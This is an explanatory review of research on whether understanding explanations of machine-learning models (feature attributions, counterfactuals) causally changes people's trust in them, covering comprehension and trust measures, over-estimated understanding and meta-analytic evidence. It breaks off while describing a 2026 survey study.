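# Does understanding a model's explanation make people trust it? Causal evidence and how far it generalises

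## The assumed chain from explanation to understanding to trust

Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) try to show people why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. A machine-learning model is a program that has learned from past examples how to turn inputs into outputs. Much of this research rests on the assumption that explanations help people understand a model, and that people who understand a model will trust it.

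A woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank's model uses her age, education, occupation, weekly working hours and sex to estimate her chance of approval at 18%, and it recommends refusal. The loan officer sees a bar chart beside the recommendation. The chart starts at 24%, the model's average output, and has a bar for each of the five inputs, called *features*. Education adds 12 percentage points, hours add 5, occupation subtracts 4, age subtracts 6 and sex subtracts 13, which leaves 18%. The percentages are illustrative, but the five features and the chart style come from experiments on loan decisions by Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025).

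The chart is an *explanation*, meaning information that a user gets about why a model gave an output or how it behaves in general. *Comprehension* is what the officer can then show she knows about the model. Kaufman and colleagues define it as knowing the model's output for a given input, and how strongly and in which direction each feature pushed that output. An officer who can identify sex as the factor that counted most against this applicant has comprehended something, whatever she feels about it. This definition is narrow. In *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023) separate comprehension, or knowing that something is so, from "enabledness", knowing how to do or decide something. The officer could read every bar correctly and still not know what to do about the refusal. Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues also warn that explanations can leave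 a false impression of understanding, so we use a separate term, *perceived understanding*, for how well a person says she understands the model.

*Trust* is the officer's attitude that the model is accurate and that she can depend on it. *Reliance* is what she does. If she refuses the loan because the model recommended refusal, she relies on the model. She might do so even if she thinks poorly of it, because bank policy leaves her little choice. *Trustworthiness* is how far the model deserves trust. *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (Kästner, Langer and colleagues, 2021) calls a system trustworthy for a person when it works properly in its context and the person would be justified in believing that it does. People can trust an untrustworthy system or fail to trust a trustworthy one. The paper's examples are a judge who puts great trust in a racist system for assessing defendants,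 and an elderly person who will not trust a navigation system despite knowing that it works.

### Kinds of explanation

The officer's chart is a *feature attribution*, an explanation that gives each feature a score for how much it raised or lowered the output. Several software tools compute these scores in different ways.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, makes many altered copies of the applicant's data and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple model *g* to the results, giving most weight to the copies that resemble her most. The chosen *g* minimises L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*), where L measures how badly *g* imitates the real model *f* in the neighbourhood π of this applicant, and Ω measures how complicated *g* is. The weights in *g* are the explanation, and they describe the real model's behaviour only for applicants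 similar to her.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. The model's output equals a base value plus one contribution per feature, *b* + φ₁ + φ₂ + …, which is the sum in the officer's chart.

ELI5, a Python package, shows the contributions in a coloured table. When the model consists of many decision trees, ELI5 follows the applicant's path through them and records how each step changes the score. The total is a score, not directly a probability.

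Anchors gives an if-then rule instead of the bars. For this applicant, the rule might be "if sex is female and weekly hours are below 40, the model refuses the application". Anchors also reports how often the model's prediction stays the same when the rule applies. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) states that once the condition holds, the remaining features can be ignored because they will hardly change the prediction.

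Ceteris-Paribus profiles (Latin for "other things being equal") give the officer a separate graph for each feature. The graph for working hours shows how the model's output would change if the applicant's hours went up or down while everything else about her stayed the same. There is no importance score, so the officer has to judge how important a feature is from how much the line rises or falls.

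A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change in the input that would have changed the output. For example, the model would have recommended approval if the applicant had worked 50 hours a week instead of 35. This may be the most useful form of explanation for the applicant, but a single counterfactual leaves most of the model's behaviour undescribed.

A language model can also write the explanation in ordinary prose. *ProfileXAI* (2025) describes a system that turns the results of SHAP, LIME or Anchors into text for machine-learning engineers, domain experts or non-technical users. This extra step can introduce errors, because the reader depends on the language model's wording as well as on the underlying attribution.

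### Where the assumption comes from

The idea that understanding leads to trust was present when these tools first appeared. Ribeiro and colleagues worried that people would not use a model they did not trust, and wrote that trust in a prediction or a whole model depends directly on how much a person understands the model's behaviour.

In the same year DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, called for proposals under the title *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. It wanted explainable models that would let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The programme ran from 2017 to 2021, with eleven teams building explainable systems and a twelfth studying the psychology of explanation. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, members of the twelfth team (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) proposed that, "by hypothesis", good and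 satisfying explanations enable users to form a good mental model, meaning their own understanding of how the system works, and that a good mental model enables appropriate trust and better performance. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019), the programme's own account, was if anything more guarded, since its version of the diagram ends in "appropriate, or inappropriate, trust".

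Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, gave understanding an even larger role. They propose that explanations produce trust, and the other things people want from them, such as usability, fairness and legal compliance, by way of understanding. In their account, understanding is a *mediator*, a variable through which a cause has its effect.

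Much of the wider literature linked explanation directly to trust, leaving out understanding and the word "appropriate". Kästner and colleagues collected a page of quotations expressing the belief that explainability is a suitable means of making people trust a system, which they named the Explainability-Trust-Hypothesis. Few of the papers that repeated this belief had tested it. Of the 78 sources that connect explainability with trust in Langer and colleagues' literature table, 67 offer no empirical investigation. Of the other 11, two found supporting evidence, three had mixed results and six were inconclusive. A later review, *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), found the same general assumption that explainability will "build trust", and again found the empirical results unclear about when it does. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) still follows DARPA in treating users' trust as the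 primary objective, though it describes calibrating that trust rather than simply increasing it.

### Explanations as grounds for distrust

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, reject the assumption. They study interpretable models, which are simple or constrained enough that people can follow the model's own reasoning without a separate tool. One of their founding principles is that such models do not necessarily create trust and may just as well enable distrust. They give people the means to decide whether to trust the model. On this view, the officer who sees the model take off 13 points because someone is a woman has learned a reason to stop using it.

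This is an argument, not an experimental finding, but the LIME paper illustrates it well. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It classified 94% of the held-out test messages correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Anyone who understood that explanation would rightly trust the classifier less.

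So Rudin's group and DARPA disagree less than it first seems. Appropriate trust in a bad model is low trust, so a chain that ends in appropriate trust already allows for explanations that make people trust a model less. Rudin's principle contradicts the shortened version of the chain, in which explanations are a way to gain people's trust.

A second difference is in what people end up understanding. LIME and similar tools describe a complex model through a simpler approximation, and Rudin and colleagues point out that an approximation can mislead. Their example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict reoffending. By their account, the news organisation ProPublica found that race mattered in an approximation of COMPAS and wrongly concluded that it mattered in the same way in COMPAS itself. A reader can fully understand such an explanation and still form a false belief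 about the model. The chain therefore needs another condition, the *correctness* of the explanation, which is how closely it matches what drives the model's output.

Others doubt that trust requires understanding. *Trust in AI* (2022) argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, because people can judge a model by giving it inputs and observing its outputs. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) had already observed that if trust means only confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model needs no interpreting. But it also shows why this definition is too narrow, since someone might trust a crime-forecasting model to predict accurately but not to account for racial bias in its training data.

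### Three claims that need different evidence

Arguments for explainable AI tend to slide between three claims.

*Explanations raise trust.* To test this, researchers can give some loan officers the chart with the recommendation and others the recommendation alone, then compare how much the two groups trust the model. This test doesn't require measuring comprehension, so if the officers with the chart report more trust, they may have understood the model better, or they may just think well of a bank that supplies charts. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis that statistically pools earlier studies, examines this link between explainability and trust.

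*People who understand more trust more.* Researchers might show every officer the same chart, test how well each one understands it, ask how far each trusts the model, and look for a correlation. An officer with a degree in statistics may read charts well and also feel at ease with models. If many officers have similar training, comprehension and trust will rise together even if neither affects the other. The training is then a *confounder*, a third factor that influences both.

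The chain depends on the claim that *raising a person's comprehension changes that person's trust*. This means that the same officer's trust would change if she came to understand the model better and nothing else about her situation changed. The claim does not specify whether trust rises or falls, because Kaufman and colleagues report a case in which better comprehension of a biased model lowered it.

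Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the other two. An attractive chart might raise trust even if nobody can read it. Understanding might also have a strong effect on trust that doesn't show up in a correlation. If half the officers work with a good model and half with a bad one, understanding could raise trust in one group and lower it in the other, leaving the average almost unchanged.

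Even if an experiment established the causal claim for the officer's chart, the result might not hold elsewhere. This is a question of *external validity*, and Kaufman and colleagues ask of their own work both whether the relationships are causal and whether they extend beyond existing tools. Their 818 participants were online volunteers, most of them with little or no knowledge of machine learning. Their survey of tools left out purely textual explanations, explanations of a model's overall behaviour, and explanations of models that work on images or free text. Langer and colleagues' model gives a reason for caution, because in it the context affects both how well an explanation produces understanding and what effects that understanding has. Stakes may matter too, since a volunteer who rates an imaginary bank has very little to lose. According to the survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate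 reliance in (X)AI*, by Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), the most influential psychological account holds that trust only comes into play when a person has something to lose.

Even a reliable way of raising trust would not always be desirable. Kästner and colleagues distinguish two reasons for wanting one. A company may want people to use its product whether or not it is any good, while society has an interest in reliable technology getting the trust it deserves. In the data behind the loan experiments, 31% of men and 11% of women received loans, and the model trained on it favoured men. An explanation that made the officer trust that model more would serve the applicant badly. Visser and colleagues call it *overtrust* when someone relies on a system and should not, and *disuse* when someone fails to rely on it and should. Lowering trust across the board reduces overtrust but increases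 disuse, so the officer needs to be able to tell which recommendations to set aside. *In AI We Trust?* (2019), a study of how to increase trust in AI-assisted decisions, closes by asking when people should distrust AI and how designers could help them do so.

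## How comprehension and trust are measured

A researcher can test whether the loan officer understands her chart or ask her whether she does, and the two methods often give different answers. Similarly, the researcher can measure trust by asking the officer how much she trusts the model or by watching whether she follows it.

### Tests of comprehension

The simplest way to measure comprehension is a quiz. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman and colleagues showed people seven loan decisions and asked three questions about each: "Will this model approve the loan for this person?", "What feature has the most predictive power for this decision?", and which factors were pushing the model towards yes or no. The comprehension score is the number of correct answers. The questions closely follow the team's definition of comprehension, but the explanations display some of the answers.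 SHAP and LIME charts both show the predicted probability, so a person can answer the first question by reading that number, without knowing what the model would do with the next applicant.

Forward simulation removes that shortcut. The participant sees an input, often with an explanation, and predicts the model's output without seeing it. The loan officer, for example, would see a new applicant's details and answer the question "What will the model recommend?" *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviews 97 user studies of explanations and describes forward simulation as one of the most prominent tests of understanding. It also lists variants in which researchers ask which of several applicants will get the highest score, what change to an application would reverse the outcome, whether raising one feature raises the output, or when the model will be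 wrong. Predicting the model's mistakes is probably closest to what the officer needs.

A forward-simulation score can mislead whether it is low or high. Rong and colleagues repeat a warning from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the test is only reasonable if the model is simple enough for a person to grasp. If the model consists of hundreds of decision trees, a low score may have more to do with the model's size than with the explanation. A high score can come from knowledge of the subject. An experienced loan officer might predict most refusals because she knows whom banks refuse, without having learned anything about this model.

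A more demanding test is to have people put the model's rule into words. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked participants to describe the pattern they thought an AI used to tell two classes apart. Two coders marked the 200 descriptions separately, agreed on 173, and settled the other 27 by discussion.

Self-rated understanding is the easiest measure of comprehension to collect. One of Kaufman and colleagues' items is "How well did you understand the way this model makes decisions?", and Rong and colleagues quote another, "I understand this decision algorithm". Neither item has a right answer, so they measure perceived understanding. In the loan experiments, the correlation between self-rated understanding and quiz scores was only .33, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

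### Three measures on the same people

Baer and colleagues combined forward simulation, rule-naming and self-ratings in an experiment on how much the correctness of an explanation matters. They recruited 200 people online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and showed them line graphs that an AI had supposedly sorted into Class A and Class B. In fact there was no AI, and the researchers had made each graph by drawing a line that wandered up and down at random and adding a peak for Class A or a valley for Class B. The added peak or valley covered 15% of the graph's length and could appear anywhere. It was hard to pick out by eye because the random line had peaks and valleys of about the same size.

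A heatmap in the style of a feature attribution showed where the feature was, but not whether it was a peak or a valley. Participants had to work out that a peak in the highlighted stretch meant Class A and a valley meant Class B.

Because the task was artificial, participants had no prior knowledge of the subject to rely on, and the researchers knew what a correct explanation looked like. Nobody knows that for certain with a real complex model. The researchers could therefore set correctness exactly, by sliding the highlighted region sideways until it overlapped the true one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Each participant saw only one of these levels, practised on 20 graphs with feedback, and then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback. Guessing would give an accuracy of about .50.

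| Correctness of the explanation | People | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

Baer and colleagues decided in advance that a drop of .10, or two extra mistakes in 20, would matter. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, and lower at 70% than at 85%. They could rule out a further drop of .10 between 70% and 55%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, because the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of .148 to a gain of .017. An explanation of this type may stop being useful below some threshold between 100% and 70%, but four levels are too few to locate it.

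The averages don't describe a typical participant. In the 100% group, whose explanations were fully correct, one cluster of people had high accuracy and another was near chance, and 28 of the 51 participants got fewer than 16 of the 20 test graphs right. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody scored above .75. So the less correct explanations mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it.

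Some people also did well at predicting but not at naming the rule, or the reverse. In the group with 100% correct explanations, 23 people got at least 16 predictions right. Of these, 12 named the rule, nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Most people in this group who named the rule also predicted well, with 12 of 14 getting at least 16 right. In the group with 85% correct explanations, only 8 of the 17 who named the rule did so. Some people may have learned to match shapes to classes without being able to state the rule. Others may have got credit for understanding they didn't have, because a brief mention of "peaks" could count as a correct answer. A study that used only one of these tests would therefore identify different people as understanding the AI, depending on which test it used.

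The self-ratings were even less accurate. Participants rated five statements about the explanations, including whether they understood how the AI worked. In the 100% group, 59% agreed that they understood. In the 70% and 55% groups, 40% and 37% still agreed, although most people in those groups did little better than guessing. Averaged over the four groups, the five ratings correlated strongly with one another (.65 to .83) but only weakly with prediction accuracy (.24 or less). All five correlated with accuracy only when explanations were fully correct (.28 to .43), and mainly because of participants who predicted well. Among those who got fewer than 16 right, the correlations ranged from −.15 to .10.

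Ratings were only weakly related to accuracy partly because people in the 55% group hardly differed in real understanding. Guessing on 20 questions with two possible answers produces a standard deviation of about .11 by luck alone, and the group's was .125. That doesn't explain the 85% group, whose scores varied a good deal more and whose ratings were still mostly unrelated to accuracy. But with about 50 people in a group, a correlation near zero is uncertain by almost .3 in either direction, and Baer and colleagues treat this part of their analysis as exploratory, so the low average across all 200 people is the firmer result.

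### Why people overrate their understanding

Psychologists knew that people overrate their understanding long before anyone tested this with explanations of AI. *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts the original experiments by Rozenblit and Keil. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow and deep knowledge, and rated how well they understood how 48 things, such as zips and can openers, work. They then wrote a step-by-step account of how four of these worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was greater for mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities, stories such as film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

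One reason may be that people hear a question about mechanism and answer an easier one about use. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" while connecting a phone to a speaker wants to know which buttons to press and has no interest in radio waves. Similarly, the loan officer might say she understands the model well because she knows how to read the chart. Another reason, *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) suggests, may be that people count whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI as their own knowledge.

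*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) was an early test of the illusion with explanations of a machine-learning model. Participants played private lenders on a fictional platform. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default, and the shading of each cell showed how much that feature had contributed to the prediction according to SHAP. The researchers guided 40 people through the task in person and then ran it with 107 online workers. Participants felt they understood the model less well after the researchers examined their understanding.

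Chromik and colleagues think feature attributions may encourage the illusion. SHAP gives each feature a single number, which leaves out how the features affect one another, so someone who has seen how a bad credit record affected a few applicants may assume that it affects everyone the same way. The result also matters for questionnaires, because people are likely to rate themselves lower after a difficult quiz than before it.

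### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

A person can also understand everything on a chart and still come away with false beliefs about the model. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. They were shown explanations of models that predict the risk of chronic disease. The explanations were of four types: a bar chart of each feature's overall importance, a map of how the prediction changes as two features vary, a counterfactual explanation, and the model itself as an equation or a decision tree. The models were simple enough for the explanations to be exactly correct, so any misunderstanding came from the reader.

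Participants judged two statements about each explanation as true, false or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation contained enough information to judge only one of them. For example, the importance chart shows whether glucose is the most important factor. It doesn't show whether raising a person's body mass index and insulin would increase the predicted risk, because it shows how much each feature matters but not whether it raises or lowers the risk.

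People judged the answerable statement correctly 85% of the time with the map, 68% with the importance chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. They did much worse on the unanswerable statements, getting 39% right with the counterfactual and significantly fewer with the other three types. "Cannot infer" was the right response to four of the eight statements each person saw, but people chose it less than twice on average. Those who did well on the answerable statements were no better at spotting the unanswerable ones.

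The confidence ratings suggest that many people held false beliefs, though some may have avoided "cannot infer" because they expected a test question to have an answer. With the importance chart and the model itself, those who wrongly judged an unanswerable statement true or false were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't tell. The importance chart would score fairly well on a quiz with only answerable questions, but such a quiz would miss the false beliefs people took from the chart.

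### Ratings of trust

Most researchers measure trust with questionnaires. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use them. Jian, Bisantz and Drury developed the most common one in 2000 for automated systems in general. People rate its 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven are favourable, such as "I am confident in the system", and five are unfavourable, such as "The system is deceptive". Many researchers reverse the scores on the unfavourable statements and average all 12 into one number.

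Researchers disagree about whether to combine trust and distrust ratings into one score. Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 people videos of a chatbot and a self-driving car, one working well and the other failing. A single scale from distrust to trust fitted the answers poorly, and separate scores for trust and distrust fitted better. The two scores correlated at −.70, whereas Jian's team had found an almost perfect −.95. Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise against ever combining them. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, found much the same two groups of statements but still consider the combined score fit for use. Both teams accept that the split could be a side effect of wording, since people sometimes misread or skim over negative statements.

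The choice affects how people like the loan officer are scored. If she is new to the model and has no view of it, she might rate every statement 2. A colleague who trusts it strongly with routine applications but distrusts it strongly with applications from women might rate every statement 6. Their combined scores would be 3.7 and 4.3, both close to the middle of the scale, so a researcher could not easily tell her lack of opinion from her colleague's strong trust and distrust.

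The questionnaire detects large differences between systems. McGrath and colleagues described an online assistant that had previously recommended either a good phone plan or a bad one. Average trust was 5.03 for the good assistant and 3.38 for the bad one. In Scharowski and colleagues' videos, the failing chatbot claimed that the sky is brown. These contrasts are so large that they provide little evidence about whether the questionnaire would detect the smaller change that a chart might make.

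Many studies instead use a single item, such as Rong and colleagues' example, "I trust the system's recommendation". Answering it takes seconds, so a researcher can repeat it after every decision, but one question can hardly cover a complicated attitude, and results from differently worded questions are difficult to compare. McGrath and colleagues offer a compromise of three statements from the longer questionnaire: that the person is confident in the AI assistant, that it is reliable, and that the person can trust it. None of the three is about integrity, meaning whether the system works fairly and in the user's interest. A loan officer could find a biased model reliable. Still, people seemed to take integrity into account, since the average on the three statements was 5.30 for an honest assistant and 2.92 for one that had put paying companies at the top of its list without saying so.

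Kaufman and colleagues wrote their own trust items and asked participants to answer them after each loan decision. One item, "This model is accurate", is about the model in the experiment. Another, "Computer models can be trusted to make human decisions", is about computer models in general, so a participant's answer could stay the same whatever she learned about the one in the experiment.

### Agreement and delegation

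Researchers can also record what people do, usually by measuring how often they agree with a model's advice. For example, when the model recommends refusing an applicant, the researcher notes whether the officer refuses. Many papers call this "observed trust", but it is a measure of reliance, and an imperfect one, because the officer might have refused the applicant anyway. A better measure records her decision before and after she sees the recommendation and counts how often she switches to match it.

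A delegation measure records whether the officer lets the model make the decision. An item might read, "Should the model decide the next application, or will you?" Röber and colleagues used delegation as an outcome. If the officer has to choose before seeing the recommendation, her choice can't depend on whether she agrees with it, but it can still depend on how tired she is or whether she wants someone else to take the blame.

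Measuring behaviour is worth the extra effort because people don't always do what they say they will. McGrath and colleagues found that trust ratings strongly predicted whether people intended to follow a system's recommendations, but they caution that intending to follow a recommendation is not the same as following it.

### More trust and better-placed trust

None of these measures shows by itself whether an explanation helped. Suppose the officer receives 100 recommendations to approve or refuse, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The table compares her decisions without a chart and with two charts. The numbers are made up.

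| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Agreement with the model | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chart | 60 | 15 | 75% | 65 |
| Chart A | 72 | 18 | 90% | 74 |
| Chart B | 70 | 5 | 75% | 85 |

Chart A makes her more willing to follow the model whether it is right or wrong, while chart B helps her tell correct advice from wrong advice. Her overall rate of agreement rises with chart A and stays the same with chart B, so judging by agreement alone makes only chart A look successful. Chart A improves her decisions only because the model is usually right, and it would make them worse if the model were usually wrong. Measuring agreement with correct and wrong advice separately avoids this problem. Rong and colleagues describe studies that treat frequent agreement with wrong advice as overtrust and infrequent agreement with correct advice as undertrust.

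Trust ratings should also be compared between reliable and unreliable models. In Scharowski and colleagues' study, average trust was 4.57 for the chatbot that answered correctly and 2.00 for the one that failed. An explanation that raised both ratings by one point would increase trust without helping people distinguish the good chatbot from the bad one. Researchers who test only one model can't make this comparison, so they need to know how much trust the model deserves before they can call a rise or fall in trust an improvement.

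### Why self-ratings go together

The easiest way to study comprehension and trust is to put "I understand how the model works" and "I trust the model" on the same questionnaire and correlate the answers. But the answers can correlate because of how people fill in questionnaires. Some agree with almost any statement, some keep to the middle of the scale, and some give everything high marks because they enjoyed the task.

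A general tendency to give high ratings can by itself produce a correlation between self-rated understanding and rated trust. Let *u* be how well a person feels she understands the model, *t* how much she trusts it, and *h* her tendency to give high ratings, so that her two questionnaire answers are *u* + *h* and *t* + *h*. Assume that *u*, *t* and *h* are independent, that *u* and *t* each have a variance of 1, and that *h* has a variance of 0.5. The answers share only *h*, so their covariance is 0.5 and their correlation is 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or .33. If *h* varies as much as the other two, the correlation rises to .50. A quiz with right answers doesn't contain *h*, so under the same assumptions the quiz score would have no correlation with rated trust.

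The ratings in Baer and colleagues' experiment look much like this. The five answers correlated strongly with each other and only weakly with performance. The comparison is imperfect because none of the five statements was about trust. The statements also overlap in meaning, so some of the correlation between the answers must be genuine.

The wording of a questionnaire can strengthen or weaken the effect of a habit of agreeing with statements. The full Jian questionnaire offers some protection because it has seven favourable and five unfavourable statements, so the answers of someone who rates everything highly partly cancel out. The three-statement version has only favourable statements, as do most measures of perceived understanding. In McGrath and colleagues' last two studies, statistical models that included the short version accounted for 85% and 88% of the variation in people's intention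 to follow the assistant, compared with 80% and 76% for the full version. The statements measuring intention were also favourable, so a habit of agreeing would produce this difference. But the researchers had also chosen the three statements partly because they correlated best with intention, which would produce the same difference.

Some trust questionnaires include items about knowledge or understanding. The last of the 12 Jian statements is "I am familiar with the system", which is closer to knowledge than to trust. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021) describes a 19-item questionnaire in which "Understanding" is one of five subscales, and the total can serve as a score for overall trust. If that total correlates with perceived understanding, this is partly because it includes the "Understanding" subscale.

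Even if people who feel they understand a model trust it more, those who actually understand it better may not. In the loan experiments, perceived and tested comprehension correlated at .33. If perceived understanding correlated with trust at .60, the correlation between tested comprehension and trust could be anywhere from −.56 to .95. People who understood the model better might trust it much more, much less or about the same, and researchers would have to test comprehension to find out which.

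A quiz that is too short or too hard can make comprehension look unrelated to trust when it isn't. Most of the differences between scores in Baer and colleagues' 55% group were due to luck. In a group like that, a true correlation of .50 between comprehension and trust would show up as only about .2.

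## What surveys and pooled correlations show

People tend to trust an AI system slightly more when it is more explainable. In *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, a meta-analysis of 90 studies, Atf and Lewis (2025) found an average correlation of .196. However, their result is about explainability rather than understanding, and a bank can make its model more explainable without its loan officers understanding it any better.

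### How large the average is

Squaring the correlation of .196 gives .038, which means that about 4% of the variation in trust goes with variation in explainability. Suppose we pick two people at random from a study with this correlation, where both sets of scores follow a bell curve. The person with the higher explainability score would also have the higher trust score 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no correlation.

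The 95% confidence interval for the average correlation runs from .174 to .218. It is narrow because the average combines 90 studies, and it doesn't give the range of correlations a researcher might find in a new study.

Two other figures describe how much the studies differ. The first, I², is 78%. This is the estimated share of the variation between the studies' results that is not explained by chance differences in who took part. Because I² is a proportion, it can be high even when the true correlations are close together.

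The second figure, tau², is the variance of the true correlations, meaning those the studies would have found with unlimited participants. Atf and Lewis estimate it at .009, so the standard deviation is about .095. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie within .196 ± 1.96 × .095, or from roughly .01 to .38. Explainability accounts for almost none of the variation in trust at the bottom of that range and 14% at the top. The average correlation is therefore a poor guide to what a bank should expect from its own charts.

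### Problems with the pooled figure

Atf and Lewis's paper has several reporting problems. For example, they call the correlation "moderate" in one place and "weak" in another. By convention, a correlation of .1 is small and .3 is medium, so "weak" is more accurate.

They also give two sets of results from a random-effects model, which allows the true correlation to differ between studies. The second set has an interval from .174 to .210 and a Z of 7.68, meaning the average is 7.68 standard errors from zero. These numbers are inconsistent, because with that Z, an average of about .19 would have an interval from roughly .145 to .242, well over twice as wide as the printed one.

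Atf and Lewis also classify 30 of the 90 studies as qualitative, although their protocol required studies to report statistics. Qualitative research on trust often consists of interviews. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, for example, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic who were trying out a model that suggests which disorder a patient should be treated for. The psychologists first made sense of the model, then considered the risks, and then decided under what conditions they would rely on it. Such interviews can reveal reasons that a rating scale misses, but they don't produce a correlation that could be pooled.

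The first set of results suggests that all 90 studies contributed a correlation, including the 30 labelled "qualitative". A tau² of .009 and an I² of 78% imply a total variance of about .0115 per study. Averaging 90 studies with that variance gives a margin of error of .022, the same as in the printed interval. With 60 studies it would be .027. The 30 studies may be mislabelled, but readers can't easily check, because the paper doesn't list the 90 studies and its bibliography has only 53 entries.

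These problems make the third decimal place meaningless, and the paper can't support much more precision than "somewhere around .2". They aren't a reason to think the true average is much higher or lower.

### What other reviews found

Several things correlate with trust more strongly than explainability does. *A Meta-Analysis of Key Influencing Factors and Their Effects on User Trust* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 65 articles about AI assistants, with 44,803 participants in total. It examined seven factors, but not explainability. The table compares its results with Atf and Lewis's average.

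| Factor | Correlation with trust | Share of variation in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Social influence (what other people think or expect) | .445 | 20% |
| Social presence (the feeling of being with someone) | .440 | 19% |
| Performance | .430 | 18% |
| Usefulness | .421 | 18% |
| Risk | −.344 | 12% |
| Ease of use | .315 | 10% |
| Human-likeness | .281 | 8% |
| Explainability, from Atf and Lewis | .196 | 4% |

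The comparison is rough because the two teams pooled different studies of different systems. Many of the factors in the upper rows are also users' own impressions, and people may call an assistant useful because they already trust it. Still, if a bank wanted its officers to trust a model, these correlations would give it more reason to look at the model's performance than at the quality of its explanations.

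Reviews that describe studies without pooling them report mixed results. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (2026) covers 20 papers on explainability. In several of them, explanations increased trust, especially when heatmaps helped people with complex visual tasks. In others, explanations slowed people down, gave them more to think about or left trust unchanged. Some of this disagreement is due to chance. The studies averaged 285 participants, and a study of that size could easily find a correlation anywhere from .09 to .31 if the true correlation were .20.

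*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) found that explanations often increased clinicians' trust in highly effective systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, though not in every study. Differences in system quality may be one reason the true correlations vary so much between studies. The same review found that clinicians often couldn't tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones, so they may still follow bad advice even if they trust better systems more on average.

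Counts of positive studies are harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) reports that trust, confidence or willingness to adopt a system rose in 28 of 57 studies. The other 29 may not have measured any of these, so the evidence may not be evenly split. The count also covers everything a system offered, such as feedback on its performance, not just explanations, and it doesn't show how large the increases were.

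Neither meta-analysis pools correlations between tested comprehension and trust. The studies needed for such an analysis may exist. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems* (2025), a preregistered review, found 229 experimental studies among 26,290 records. Its reviewers rate how precisely each study defines and measures psychological concepts, which would help to separate studies that use quizzes from those that use self-ratings.

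### Path models of questionnaire answers

Some researchers use questionnaires to examine understanding itself. They typically ask people to rate a system on several qualities, then fit a *path model*, a diagram in which arrows connect the qualities. The researchers choose which way the arrows point. Each arrow has a coefficient. For an arrow from understanding to trust, the coefficient is how many standard deviations higher trust is among people whose understanding is one standard deviation higher, when everything else with an arrow to trust is the same.

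An influential early example is Shin's (2021) study of automated news recommendations, *The effects of explainability and causability on perception, trust, and acceptance*. Besides explainability, Shin examined "causability", the extent to which users can understand the explanations they get. Shin concluded that explanations of why the system recommends an article "generate" trust, while causability gives users emotional confidence. "Generate" is a causal word, and other researchers use similar language when they retell such findings. Kelly and colleagues write that Shin found users' trust "increased when they were able to comprehend explanations in causal terms". This suggests that the same users came to trust a system more as they understood it better, which a questionnaire that people fill in once cannot show.

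Rehman (2026) is more careful about this in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*. Rehman surveyed university students and early-career professionals in South Korea in May and June 2026. Each participant chose one AI system they had used and rated it on 21 statements, three for each of seven qualities. Three more statements covered their general knowledge of AI. After removing 93 incomplete questionnaires and 28 duplicates, Rehman had 342 responses.

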